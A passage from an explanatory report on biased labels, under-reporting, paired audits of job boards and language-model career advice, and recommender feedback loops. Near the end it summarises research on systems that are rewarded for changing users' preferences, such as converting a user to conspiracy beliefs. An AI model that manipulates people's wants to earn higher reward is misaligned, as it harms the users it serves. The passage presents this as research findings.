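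Doctors corrected little of the error. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2 percent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. With the same inputs and training process, this cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The manufacturer and the researchers planned to include the change in a later version of the product.

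### What followed, up to 2026

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group on the day the study appeared, telling the company to show that its product, Impact Pro, was not racially discriminatory or to stop using it. According to Government Technology, the company replied that the researchers had found its cost model "highly predictive of cost". That was true, but it didn't address whether the product was discriminatory. Milliman (2020), which also sells risk models, used the study's definition of bias to test its own models.

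Some of the same researchers went on to work with dozens of providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) draws on that work and reports that biased algorithms are in use throughout health care. A federal review that Congress requested in 2020, *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, screened 11,500 citations and included 58 studies. Of these, 41 looked only at ways to reduce disparities, and 14 looked only at an algorithm's effect on them.

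Regulators initially focused on a different error, the use of race as an input. A 2024 federal rule bans discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care. The rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, also requires hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or some other characteristics. Such a search might have found the 2019 algorithm because it used age and sex, but wouldn't have identified race as the problem. These provisions survived a court ruling that struck out other parts of the rule, according to PolicyRisk's *Court Strips Gender Identity Rules From 2024 Health Nondiscrimination Rule*.

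Title VI of the Civil Rights Act also bans race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The US health department's regulations had applied this ban to practices with a discriminatory effect as well as those with a discriminatory purpose, but in July 2026 the department announced that it was ending liability for effects alone (HHS, 2026). LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains that the change took effect immediately and without public consultation. A cost label is a clear example of what the old provisions covered, because it can disadvantage Black patients without anybody intending it.

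Hospitals can still check algorithms themselves. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI* (Runquist, 2026) gives hospital leaders a checklist to use before buying an algorithm and sample clauses for contracts with suppliers.

### Faults that nobody reports

Complaints are a poor proxy for need because people don't report every problem. New York's 311 service receives over 3 million reports a year of problems such as fallen trees and potholes. If a neighbourhood reports few, its streets may be in good condition or its residents may not be reporting problems. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove that a city can't tell which from a list of reported problems alone.

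One way to estimate how often people report problems is to use repeated reports of the same problem, which many cities log but researchers often discard. The first report shows that the problem exists, and any further reports before an inspector arrives show how often people report it. Dividing the number of further reports by the number of days between the first report and the inspector's arrival gives the reporting rate. One divided by that rate gives the average number of days before a new problem is first reported.

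Suppose residents of both districts in the town reported 40 potholes last winter, and inspectors took ten days to reach each one.

| | Station Road | Hillside |
|---|---|---|
| Potholes reported | 40 | 40 |
| Days between first report and inspection, in total | 400 | 400 |
| Further reports in that time | 80 | 20 |
| Reports per pothole per day | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Average wait before the first report | 5 days | 20 days |
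| Chance that nobody has reported a pothole after 20 days | 2% | 37% |

The equal counts hide worse roads in Hillside, where nobody has yet reported many of the potholes. The method assumes that reports of a pothole arrive independently and at a steady rate. The analyst must also choose the counting period carefully, because stopping just before the second report, for example, would always give zero further reports.

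Liu and colleagues applied the method to street-tree reports made to New York's parks department between 2017 and 2020, and to over 900,000 reports in Chicago. They adjusted for the type of problem, the tree's condition and the risk that inspectors recorded. The estimated average wait for a first report in two New York boroughs was:

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
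| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots affecting a sewer or pavement | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

The reporting rate differed by up to three times between smaller areas, such as downtown Manhattan and parts of Queens. In New York, people reported faster in neighbourhoods that were denser, richer, whiter or had more graduates, but each of these links was modest. A one standard deviation increase in the white share of the population went with a 5.8 percent higher reporting rate, and the poverty rate had no clear link to reporting after adjusting for the type of problem. Chicago's results for density and the share of Black residents pointed the same way, but some of the others didn't.

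Relying on complaint counts would have led the city to focus on the wrong neighbourhoods. Neighbourhoods with more reported problems per tree had slightly lower estimated reporting rates, so a low count did not indicate under-reporting. As a check, the researchers used storms, because they knew roughly when the damage occurred.

Slow reporting explained only part of the delay. The city dealt with the most dangerous tree problems within 2 days of when they occurred in Manhattan and within 14 days in Queens, where residents also waited longer for inspections and repairs. In the Bronx, residents reported problems quickly but the city was slow to fix them, so encouraging more calls there would achieve little. The parks department was considering ranking jobs by when the problem probably began, sending more staff to areas with slow reporting, and inspecting those areas without waiting for a call.

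The method works best for public faults that several strangers might see. It does not easily handle bed bugs or other problems inside a home, because the few people affected are likely to talk to each other before anyone calls. Many of the cleaner's most important needs, such as a broken boiler, are of this kind, and she may have told only her landlord. A city also cannot assume that poor areas always report less, since Liu and colleagues cite evidence that marginalised communities in India tend to use formal channels while dominant groups rely on informal ones.

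### Trips that nobody could take

Transport planners face a harder version of this problem, because a city can inspect its streets for unreported fallen trees but can't inspect trips that nobody was able to take. Suppose an estate in Hillside has a bus every two hours, or eight a day, and 50 people use it daily. A planner who treats demand as fixed would forecast that a bus every 15 minutes would carry the same 50 people on 64 buses, fewer than one on each. But if the frequent bus let people reach jobs on time and 400 used it, the forecast would be too low by a factor of eight, and nobody would discover this unless the frequent bus ran.

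*From Demand to System Co-Shaping* (2026), a review of transport research, finds that models often treat demand as fixed or only weakly responsive to the service. These models remain essential for large-scale planning, but they can show where and when people travel, not whether they would accept a new timetable. Operators also have a financial reason to follow past demand. *Data-Driven Computation of the Accessibility Provided by Demand-Responsive Transport* (2025) explains that operators can afford only a few stops and infrequent buses where demand is weak and scattered, which leaves people there with poor access.

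Some designers try to account for the missing trips. *Bilevel Optimization and Heuristic Algorithms for Integrating Latent Demand into the Design of Large-Scale Transit Systems* (2022) includes morning commuters who drive alone from East Atlanta, a large and generally underserved area, as people who might switch to a new service. This corrects part of the error, but it would still leave out the cleaner, who has no car and took a job within walking distance, because it adds only people who already get to work by car.

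Need can also be measured without using trips. *Beyond the Desert Label* (2026) scores American neighbourhoods on how vulnerable their residents are to poor transport, and compares the scores with the service each neighbourhood has. The usual measure of vulnerability includes the number of households without a car. In places built around driving, that number can be misleadingly low, since a poor household may buy a car only because there is no bus. The study therefore also builds a version that partly replaces this number with an estimate of how many low-income households were forced to own a car.

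A planner can also count the jobs, shops and clinics that people could reach in a given time. The study of demand-responsive transport did this in a simulation of Acireale, in Italy, and found that replacing conventional buses with ones that change route to suit passengers improved access and spread it more evenly. Such a count suits a town that aims at capabilities, because it measures what people can do. But it doesn't predict how many people will travel, so the town would still need a trial to decide how many buses to buy.

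American transport agencies now have less legal reason to look for such gaps, because the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) ended liability for discriminatory effects under its own Title VI regulations in June, a month before the health department did.

### Choosing a label

A team choosing what its system predicts can work through four steps, shown here for the town's nurse visits.

1. **Name the need without mentioning a record.** "Adults whose blood pressure is dangerously high" passes this test, while "people who use the clinic most" doesn't. The need should also match what the service can do. Extra nursing care mainly prevents emergencies, so the cost of emergencies is a better label for it than total cost.
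2. **List what stands between the need and the record.** For the cleaner to appear in the spending data, she has to suspect that something is wrong, get time off, reach the clinic, have her blood pressure taken and collect her medicine. The team should ask who is likely to drop out at each point. Low expectations belong on the list too, since someone who expects little from a clinic may not go.
3. **Compare groups at equal scores.** The comparison needs a measure of the need that does not depend on the same obstacles. The town could pick 100 adults with similar scores from each district, at random, and take their blood pressure at home. If readings typically vary by 15 points between people, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points. That is probably precise enough to detect a gap like the 5.7 points that Obermeyer and colleagues found.
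4. **Change the label, or model the reporting.** If another record misses fewer people, the team can train on that and repeat the comparison. If every record has the same gap, the team has to estimate how often the need gets recorded in each group and adjust for it, as the pothole method does.

Suppose the home checks in Hillside suggest that half of the people with high blood pressure have a diagnosis. Dividing the 150 diagnoses by 0.5 gives 300, the true number. If the survey can only place the share between 40 and 60 percent, the estimate ranges from 250 to 375, still well above the 150 on record. But the correction only estimates the district's total, not which undiagnosed residents are ill. The town can use it to send more nurses to Hillside, but the nurses would have to go door to door to find those residents.

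### Better labels also depend on access

Allocating visits by diagnoses instead of spending gave Hillside 38 visits when it should have had 50. The count of chronic conditions in the 2019 study has the same weakness, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it is counted. Black patients in that study were sicker than white patients but had fewer outpatient visits, 4.31 a year against 4.94. If some of their illnesses went undiagnosed as a result, the real gap between Black and white patients with equal scores was wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8. Blood tests are harder to distort, but someone has to order them, and the data left out people who never registered with the hospital.

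Gaps of this kind can also affect a model's inputs. Doctors often estimate disease risk partly from family history, which medical records capture less completely for Black patients. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* compares a model that ignores race with one that uses race to adjust for this gap. The race-blind model underestimated the risk for Black participants. They made up 66.1 percent of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk under that model, and 74.4 percent under the adjusted one.

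This complicates the move away from race-based clinical tools, which KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports in a growing number of medical specialties and institutions. Some had good reason. A standard formula for kidney function included an adjustment that implied Black people's kidneys were healthier than those of otherwise similar white people, and *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* warns that this could limit Black patients' access to transplants. Whether to include race therefore depends on whether the adjustment makes up for missing records or adds an error, and comparing patients of different races who have equal scores can help show which.

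All of these corrections require the town to know at least some people's condition from a source other than its usual records. A yearly home check of a few hundred randomly chosen adults would provide that, and it would include the cleaner's neighbours who have never been to a clinic. Some people will refuse the check, and if they are also the ones who avoid doctors, the survey will still underestimate illness in Hillside.

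## Checking job and education recommendations for inherited limits

The home checks work because a nurse can measure blood pressure without relying on the clinic's records, but nobody can measure which jobs the town's job board should have shown the cleaner. An auditor can still test whether the board shows different jobs to two people whose profiles differ only in sex, or only in a detail that suggests family income. Researchers have run such tests on live job boards and on chatbots that give career advice. There is much less evidence about course and college recommendations.

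### How a job board chooses what to show

A job recommender scores every vacancy for each user and lists the highest scores first. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main designs. Some match workers to vacancies by occupation, skills and location, some learn from clicks, and large boards such as LinkedIn and Indeed combine methods. Developers also choose different outcomes to predict, including clicks, applications and hires. The cleaner's limits can affect each of these kinds of data.

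The simplest method compares the text of her profile with the text of an advert. The board can apply rules, such as whether she has the required certificate, or convert both texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measure how close they are. Her profile lists nine years of cleaning and gives cleaning as the work she wants, because that was the work she could get. Class can affect a profile in the same way. A graduate whose parents paid her rent during an unpaid internship has an office job on her profile, while one whose parents couldn't afford to does not. Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, notes that if the embeddings link certain jobs with one sex, the link affects every ranking that uses those embeddings.

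Her own applications are more personal evidence, but people don't apply for everything they want. In Bied and colleagues' model, someone applies only if the expected gain is worth the effort. Suppose a bookkeeping job would be worth 1 more to the cleaner than carrying on as she is, and applying is worth the time and worry only if she expects to gain more than 0.1. If she thinks she has an even chance of getting the job, her expected gain is 0.5 and she applies. If she thinks her chance is one in twenty, her expected gain is 0.05 and she doesn't apply, so her application record looks the same as if she disliked bookkeeping.

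A job board can also recommend whatever similar users chose, a method called collaborative filtering. If most Hillside cleaners with children went on to apply to care homes, the board will show care homes to the next cleaner who applies for the same jobs. Even if her mother can mind the children until seven, the recommendations will still reflect other women's lack of childcare.

Recruiters' behaviour is evidence of what recruiters want. If office managers rarely open profiles from Hillside, a job board that favours employers who have shown interest will show its residents fewer office jobs. A job board that learns from past hires has the same problem.

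Bied and colleagues argue that a job board should combine how much someone would gain from a job with their chance of getting it. In two randomised experiments with the French public employment service, job seekers responded better to lists that combined preferences with hiring prospects than to lists based on either alone. Ranking jobs by predicted applications came fairly close to the best possible ranking on the researchers' own measure of welfare, so the theoretical flaw in that method did little harm in that setting.

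That measure takes each person's present fallback as given, which matters for people with little money. Leaving aside the cost of applying, it values a vacancy at the chance of being hired times ln(1 + exp(value of the job − value of continuing to search)). Suppose two unemployed women both value bookkeeping at 2 and cleaning at 1, and each has a 30 percent chance of getting the bookkeeping job and a 60 percent chance of getting the cleaning job. One has savings, so continuing to search is worth 2 to her, while it is worth 0 to the other.

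| | Score for bookkeeping | Score for cleaning | Listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with savings | 0.21 | 0.19 | Bookkeeping |
| Woman without savings | 0.64 | 0.79 | Cleaning |

The second list is probably right for someone who has to pay rent on Friday. But a job board that ranked jobs this way would show poorer people jobs that are easier to get, even if it ignored sex and address and everyone had the same tastes.

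### Paired accounts on Chinese job boards

The most thorough outside test of live job boards is Zhang and Kuhn's *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems* (2025). They created 2,240 fictitious job seekers on China's four largest job boards, in pairs identical except for declared gender and a matching first name. Both members of a pair held the same kind of job and wanted another in the same occupation, industry and city. Zhang and Kuhn published both profiles at the same moment and recorded which adverts the board showed to each. On three occasions over the next eight weeks, they used each account to apply to its top ten recommendations.

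The lists were mostly the same, with 87.6% of the adverts that an account saw also going to its twin. The table shows how the men's lists differed from the women's, first among the adverts that only one twin saw and then across all adverts.

| Feature of the jobs | Men's minus women's, unshared adverts | Men's minus women's, all adverts |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | +1.5% | +0.2% |
| Experience required | +7.2% | +0.9% |
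| Employer with 1,000 or more staff | +2.7 points | +0.3 points |
| Stereotypically female wording | −0.58 standard deviations | −0.07 |
| Stereotypically male wording | +0.13 standard deviations | +0.02 |

Zhang and Kuhn scored the 172 most common words and phrases in the adverts using published word lists, two surveys and ChatGPT. Adverts that only women saw were more likely to mention patience, care, maternity leave, eight-hour days and facial appearance. Adverts that only men saw were more likely to mention leadership, night work, overtime and working under pressure.

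When the accounts first went live, they had clicked on nothing and no recruiter had seen them, so the board had only their profiles to work with. The profiles differed only in gender, so any systematic gap in the first lists had to come from that. Those lists already had gaps in experience, employer size and wording about as large as those in the whole experiment. The pay gap was smaller at that point, and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

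Recruiters had a smaller effect. During the first two weeks, when recruiters could view the profiles but the accounts were inactive, the share of adverts shown to only one account in a pair rose from 9.7 to 12.2 percent. Lists also differed more within pairs whose profiles had more views. Zhang and Kuhn call this evidence suggestive, because a shortage of workers in some occupations could increase both the number of views and the difference between lists. The accounts' own applications contributed little, though the gap in stereotypically female wording widened over the rounds.

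The gaps may be small partly because both members of a pair asked for the same narrow type of job, and the boards mostly showed them jobs of that type. The experiment therefore can't show whether a woman who leaves the choice open would see different occupations. The fictitious workers were also graduates earning about twice the average urban wage, so the results may not apply to people like the cleaner.

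### Whose choices are in the match

In this experiment, most of the gap was there before a woman had picked anything. This gives little support to the simplest account of how recommenders entrench disadvantage, in which a job board learns from what a woman picks among poor options and recommends more of the same.

However, the experiment was poorly suited to detecting that process. The accounts applied to whatever jobs were at the top of the list, without constraints such as childcare or the time of the last bus. A real woman who skips every advert with night shifts gives the job board a pattern it can learn from, which these accounts did not. Zhang and Kuhn note that real applicants' choices could make the gaps larger or smaller.

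What looks like a match between a profile and an advert may also reflect other people's choices. Zhang and Kuhn point out that a job board could train its matching on past applications and recruiters' responses, or recommend jobs that earlier users with similar profiles applied for. Either way, the effect would appear in the first list, before the new user had clicked on anything, and the audit would count it as matching by profile. So a new user may see day jobs because thousands of earlier women applied for day jobs, some of them because they had no childcare. The matching systems may equally have learned the link between women and day jobs from ordinary text, or from employers who prefer women for such work. An outsider can't tell these explanations apart, but the company could by retraining its matching without the old applications and checking whether the gap shrinks.

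Zhang and Kuhn suggest that removing gender from the inputs would probably narrow the gaps they found. It would help the cleaner less, because her work history also reflects her limited options.

### Equal totals in Barcelona

Most job seekers also depend on people who search for and shortlist candidates. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the service that Barcelona's city council runs to fill vacancies. Its staff search for candidates on a commercial platform and send employers a shortlist. The data covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between 2017 and 2022.

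Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men, and the average was lower for women in 15 of 20 sectors. The audit also compared the shares of matched women and men who reached a shortlist. The women's rate divided by the men's is the disparate impact ratio, and American guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

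| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |

Galdón-Clavell argues that women's preferences can't explain the full-time gap, because staff choose the matches. That seems too strong, since a candidate may have told staff which hours she could work. The data also lacked information on skills and experience, so it's impossible to tell from them whether equally qualified men and women fared differently. Still, an auditor who had looked only at total hires would have missed where women lost ground.

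### Career advice from chatbots

A chatbot may know much less about a user than a job board does. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent 86,000 queries to language models about negotiating a job offer. The candidates had the same occupations, qualifications and experience, and differed only in the cues to their gender. None of them mentioned children, family or what they wanted from the job.

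In the larger of two experiments, which signalled gender through names and pronouns, all four models recommended a lower salary target for women. The average gap ranged from $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models also ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate. The odds that remote or hybrid work ranked higher were 2.3 times as great for women as for men, and the ratio for parental leave was similar. Share options and help with relocation ranked higher for men. In the other experiment, where the models answered freely, 80 percent of mentions of childcare support were in advice to women.

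Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each of the 25 terms with a caregiver or a breadwinner. The models' priorities for women and men correlated with these ratings at 0.71, in the stereotypical direction.

Born and colleagues argue that even an accurate average is a poor basis for advising a woman who has said nothing about her own wishes. The models' recommendations could be defended as good guesses, since women on average may care more about flexible hours, and a chatbot that knows nothing else about a woman could be right more often by prioritising those hours. But Born and colleagues point out that the average reflects the conditions in which women choose, including who is expected to look after children and what employers penalise. They cite research suggesting that the difference between men's and women's stated preferences for family-friendly terms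 shrinks when people see the long-term cost in pay. A chatbot could avoid guessing by asking one question about what the user wants.

The study didn't test whether anyone follows the advice, and its prompts were in English and about American jobs. It also can't show where in training the pattern arose.

Models are much less consistent when they choose between candidates. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave six small open models 332,044 real Indian job adverts and asked whether an equally qualified Mr X or Ms X should get the interview. The share of interviews that went to women ranged from 1.4 percent with Ministral to 87.3 percent with Gemma. They then adjusted each model so that women got exactly half the interviews, and compared the pay of the jobs for which it picked women and men. The women's jobs paid about 9 percent less with Llama 3.1 and 57 percent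 less with Ministral, but about 16 percent more with Llama 3. A company could therefore give women half of all interviews but mostly for lower-paid jobs.

In a smaller test, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, asked GPT-5 three times to suggest a job for each of 24 invented Italian graduates. They found no significant difference between men and women in job titles or industries (p = 0.27 and 0.38), but GPT-5 used more adjectives such as "empathetic" for women and more about leadership for men. With 36 answers for each gender, the test could detect only large differences in job titles, so it is weak evidence that the suggestions were equal. For example, the model suggested human resources roles five times for women and once for men, which could easily be chance or part of a real pattern.

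Averages can also hide differences that matter to a person who asks only once. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, collected real questions about education, jobs, money and health from online forums and gave several models a man's and a woman's version of each. Neither gender got more informative answers overall in any of the four areas. On most individual questions, one version got a noticeably better answer, but these differences cancelled out across questions.

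### Courses, colleges and family income

No published audit appears to have tested a live course or college recommender by family income the way Zhang and Kuhn tested job boards by gender. The nearest evidence comes from asking chatbots about invented students.

Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, had six models act as school counsellors and collected 243,000 multiple-choice answers. Each student description appeared with different labels, such as "low-income" or "affluent", and once with no label. The models answered on four-point scales, one of which ran from service-industry work to a professional career.

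When the models had almost no information beyond the label, low-income students scored 0.59 below the unlabelled student on graduation planning and affluent students scored 0.39 above, a gap of nearly one point. Across the income and class labels, the average distance from the unlabelled student fell from 0.31 with minimal information to 0.08 when the description gave average grades and attendance. GPT-5.2 showed the least bias of the six models, and Grok 4.1 Fast differentiated most by class.

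Those answers are only ratings. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models to recommend actual universities to 360 invented students, who varied in gender, nationality and economic class and wanted to apply for a master's degree. The study scored each university by its place in a world ranking. The average ranks below are converted from those scores and count any university outside the top 1,200 as 1,200th.

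| Model | Average rank suggested to high-class students | Average rank suggested to low-class students |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 44 | 514 |
| Llama 3.1 | 116 | 249 |
| Gemma | 416 | 539 |

Some of this could be sensible advice, since a poorer student may need somewhere cheaper or nearer. But the prompt also asked for universities where the student had a good chance of acceptance, and a model can infer almost nothing about that from a student's class. Shailya and colleagues object that the models screened out universities that offer scholarships. They had no data on fees or scholarships, so they couldn't tell how much of the difference was justified. They also warn that larger models may behave differently.

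Family income can also change how a model teaches. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) found that all four models it tested gave more complex explanations of science and maths problems to students with high-income profiles, in both India and the United States. In one comparison using Indian profiles, the difference was 0.43 of a school grade. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025), however, language models making college admission decisions sometimes favoured low-income applicants. These studies make it fairly clear that a stated family income can change a model's advice, but they don't show how often real students state it, or whether the advice changes where they apply.

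### Running a paired audit

The town could test its own board in a few weeks and base much of the design on the studies above. What a gap in recommendations can show depends on how the auditor makes the two accounts in each pair differ.

| The two accounts differ in | What a gap between their lists would show |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How much lists vary by chance |
| Declared gender, before any clicks | The board uses gender in matching |
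| Street or school, before any clicks | The board uses a clue to family income |
| Whether recruiters can see the profile | Recruiters' reactions change the list |
| Past applications only | How closely the board follows earlier choices |

Many audits leave out the first row. Job boards spread good vacancies among applicants, so two identical people may see different adverts. The 12.4 percent of adverts that Zhang and Kuhn's pairs didn't share is therefore not in itself a measure of bias. Differences between a chatbot's answers aren't either, because it can answer the same question differently each time.

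The last row describes a test that Zhang and Kuhn couldn't run with their accounts. The auditor would create two identical profiles, using one to apply only to jobs that finish by three, as a parent without childcare would, and the other to apply to the same number of jobs with any hours. After a month, the auditor would use both profiles to ask for any office work. If the board then shows the first profile far fewer full-time office jobs than the second, it has mistaken the need to finish by three for a preference.

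An audit by class needs more care than one by gender, because clues to class also contain information useful for making recommendations. A home address affects the journey to work, so the auditor should compare a poorer and a richer street equally far from the offices. Names can suggest class or ethnicity as well as gender, which is why Born and colleagues used several for each gender. For a chatbot, the auditor should include both vague and detailed questions, since the gap by income was largest when the model had the least information.

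Both accounts should log in at the same time, because the available adverts change by the hour. An auditor who reads only the first list doesn't need to send applications, so recruiters don't waste time on fictitious applicants. Some job boards may block accounts that look suspicious, as happened to a few of Zhang and Kuhn's accounts.

An auditor can easily overstate the results by counting every advert as a separate observation. Yadav describes a similar error in a test on embeddings, which gave seemingly overwhelming evidence for a difference of 0.0046 in average similarity because it treated hundreds of millions of comparisons as independent, although they came from only a few thousand biographies. The right unit here is the pair of accounts, since each pair sees dozens of adverts. If the pay gap within a pair typically varies by 5 percentage points, 100 pairs give a standard error of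 0.5 points, which is too large to detect the 0.2 percent gap on the Chinese boards. Detecting that gap would take about 2,500 pairs.

Finally, the auditor should compare pay, hours and occupation at every stage the board records. In Barcelona the totals looked fine, but gaps appeared in particular pay bands and in full-time work.

### When identical profiles get identical jobs

A job board can pass tests that compare identical profiles and still perpetuate the effects of unequal options, because the profiles reflect which options people had. Suppose the board shows bookkeeping jobs to 60 percent of people with office experience and 10 percent of people without it, wherever they live. Suppose also that, judging by a short bookkeeping test, everyone with office experience could do the job, and so could 40 percent of people without it.

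| | Hillside | Station Road |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with office experience | 10% | 50% |
| See bookkeeping jobs, if they have office experience | 60% | 60% |
| See bookkeeping jobs, if they don't | 10% | 10% |
| See bookkeeping jobs, all residents | 15% | 35% |
| See bookkeeping jobs, among residents who could do them | 21% | 46% |

A paired audit that changed only the address would correctly find no gap. Yet among people who could do the work, those in Station Road are more than twice as likely to see the jobs, because more of them had a bus to the offices in the past. The last row uses the same kind of comparison that exposed the problem with the hospital algorithm, with ability to do the job in place of illness. This comparison requires a test of ability that doesn't depend on having had the job and is short enough for tired people to finish.

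The objection to treating experience this way is that employers do care about it. If a job board shows the cleaner forty bookkeeping jobs and every employer insists on two years in an office, it wastes her time. So the auditor has to ask employers which jobs require the experience and which adverts merely mention it.

The same problem limits an encouraging finding about students. Adamczyk and colleagues found that grades and attendance made advice depend much less on the label "low-income". But a student may have lower grades because she works every evening to help with the rent. A counselling system that gave the same advice to students with the same grades would pass the audit and still steer her towards a less ambitious course. It would do better to ask how many hours she works, and the auditor could then check whether the answer changes the advice.

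Zhang and Kuhn point out that a job board that uses gender to predict who wants flexible hours saves time for women who do want them, but makes it harder for other women to find a good match. They suggest asking people for more detail about what they are looking for. The board would then not have to guess, but a woman who has to leave by three will probably write that she wants to finish by three, and the board will hide full-time jobs from her until she changes her answer. The form could ask separately which hours she would like, which she can manage at the moment, and when that might change. If she answers that her son starts nursery in September, the auditor can log in on 1 October and check whether the board is showing full-time jobs again.

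## How recommendations narrow the data collected next

Most recommenders work in a cycle. They estimate what someone likes from her past clicks, show her the options with the highest estimates, record how she responds, and update the estimate with the new clicks. The log can't contain a response to an advert that never appeared, so each round of data covers only what the last estimate favoured. The auditor who logs in on 1 October may find the board still hiding full-time jobs, because for months the woman has clicked only on jobs from lists without any. The board that listed only its two top-scoring jobs lost all its data on bookkeeping in one round, but a loop can also narrow the data gradually.

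### Nine clicks to one

Suppose a man in Hillside likes cleaning jobs and office jobs equally, and clicks on half of the adverts he sees for either. Before the new bus route opened, the board showed him 18 cleaning adverts and 2 office adverts, so he has nine clicks on cleaning and one on office work. The table shows his average record after 100 more clicks under three rules for choosing which adverts to show him.

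| What the board shows | Clicks on cleaning | Clicks on office work | Office share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each category in proportion to his past clicks | 99 | 11 | 10% |
| Only the category with more clicks | 109 | 1 | 1% |
| Both categories equally often | 59 | 51 | 46% |

Under the proportional rule, his next click is on cleaning with probability 0.9, which would raise cleaning's share to 10 out of 11. Otherwise the share falls to 9 out of 11. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.9, and the same calculation applies to every later click. Individual records drift, and in the long run about 37 percent of people who start where he did end up with more than 95 percent of their clicks on cleaning. Only about one in 500 end up with more clicks on office work than on cleaning. On average, more data never corrects the original imbalance, even though he likes both kinds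 of job equally. Gaps like those between men's and women's first lists on the Chinese job boards could persist in the same way.

Real boards usually list the highest-scoring adverts first, which is closer to the second row. Under that rule he never sees another office advert, and the board's prediction that he will click on cleaning adverts is always right.

If the board also logs what it showed him, it can divide clicks by showings and get a click rate of 50 percent for both categories. But it showed him only two office adverts, so the office estimate depends on luck. He had a one in four chance of skipping both, and a board that then showed only the category with the higher click rate would never offer him a third.

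### Narrower data or a changed person

In this example, the man's tastes stay the same and only the record of them narrows. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) uses "filter bubble" to mean only that a system shows people a limited selection, and "echo chamber" to mean that repeated exposure strengthens or weakens a person's interest.

Showing people a narrower range of options can also change what they want. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, review further evidence that people come to like some things because they have done them. After a year of cleaning adverts, the man might care less about office work than he did, but his log would look the same whether or not his interest had fallen. The board could find out by showing him 20 office adverts. He would click on about ten if his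 interest were unchanged, and about two if it had fallen to a fifth of what it was.

### Which version of the person to serve

If a system can change what people want, its designer has to decide which of their wants it should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematical model of a decision-making system so that the person's reward function can change, partly in response to what the system does.

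Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He scores the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who scores each later one +100. Over three rounds the total is +100, so a system rewarded for Bob's reaction at each moment will convert him. They also prove, for a simple class of cases, that a system that plans far enough ahead will change a person if the changed person would give higher average scores in the long run. Planning less far ahead would protect Bob, but it would not stop clickbait, which is rewarded at once and reduces the user's trust later.

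They compare eight targets, and each has a cost.

| Whose judgement the system serves | Cost |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards the system for making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | Can lock in wishes that the person would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them do better than that |
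| The person at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | Often leaves the system with nothing to do |
| The person now, ignoring all later effects | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| One version that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to justify the choice |
| Every version the person could become, all of whom must prefer the system to its absence | May permit only inaction |

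Training a reward model once and then optimising for it comes closest to serving the preferences a person had at the start. For someone whose hopes have already shrunk, that would be the worst time to fix those preferences. If Bob is a believer when training begins, the system keeps him one and pulls him back if he recovers. Retraining doesn't necessarily help, because by then he may ask for more of the same.

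The last target is the most cautious, but it fails the cleaner whose wish for bookkeeping has faded. If she had childcare and her wish revived, she would want to see bookkeeping adverts. The job board may not show her any if she would rather not scroll past them now.

Carroll and colleagues use toy examples and assume that the system already knows how each version of the person would judge everything. Their examples prove that each target can fail, but do not measure how often it would. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count.

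### What happens to simulated users

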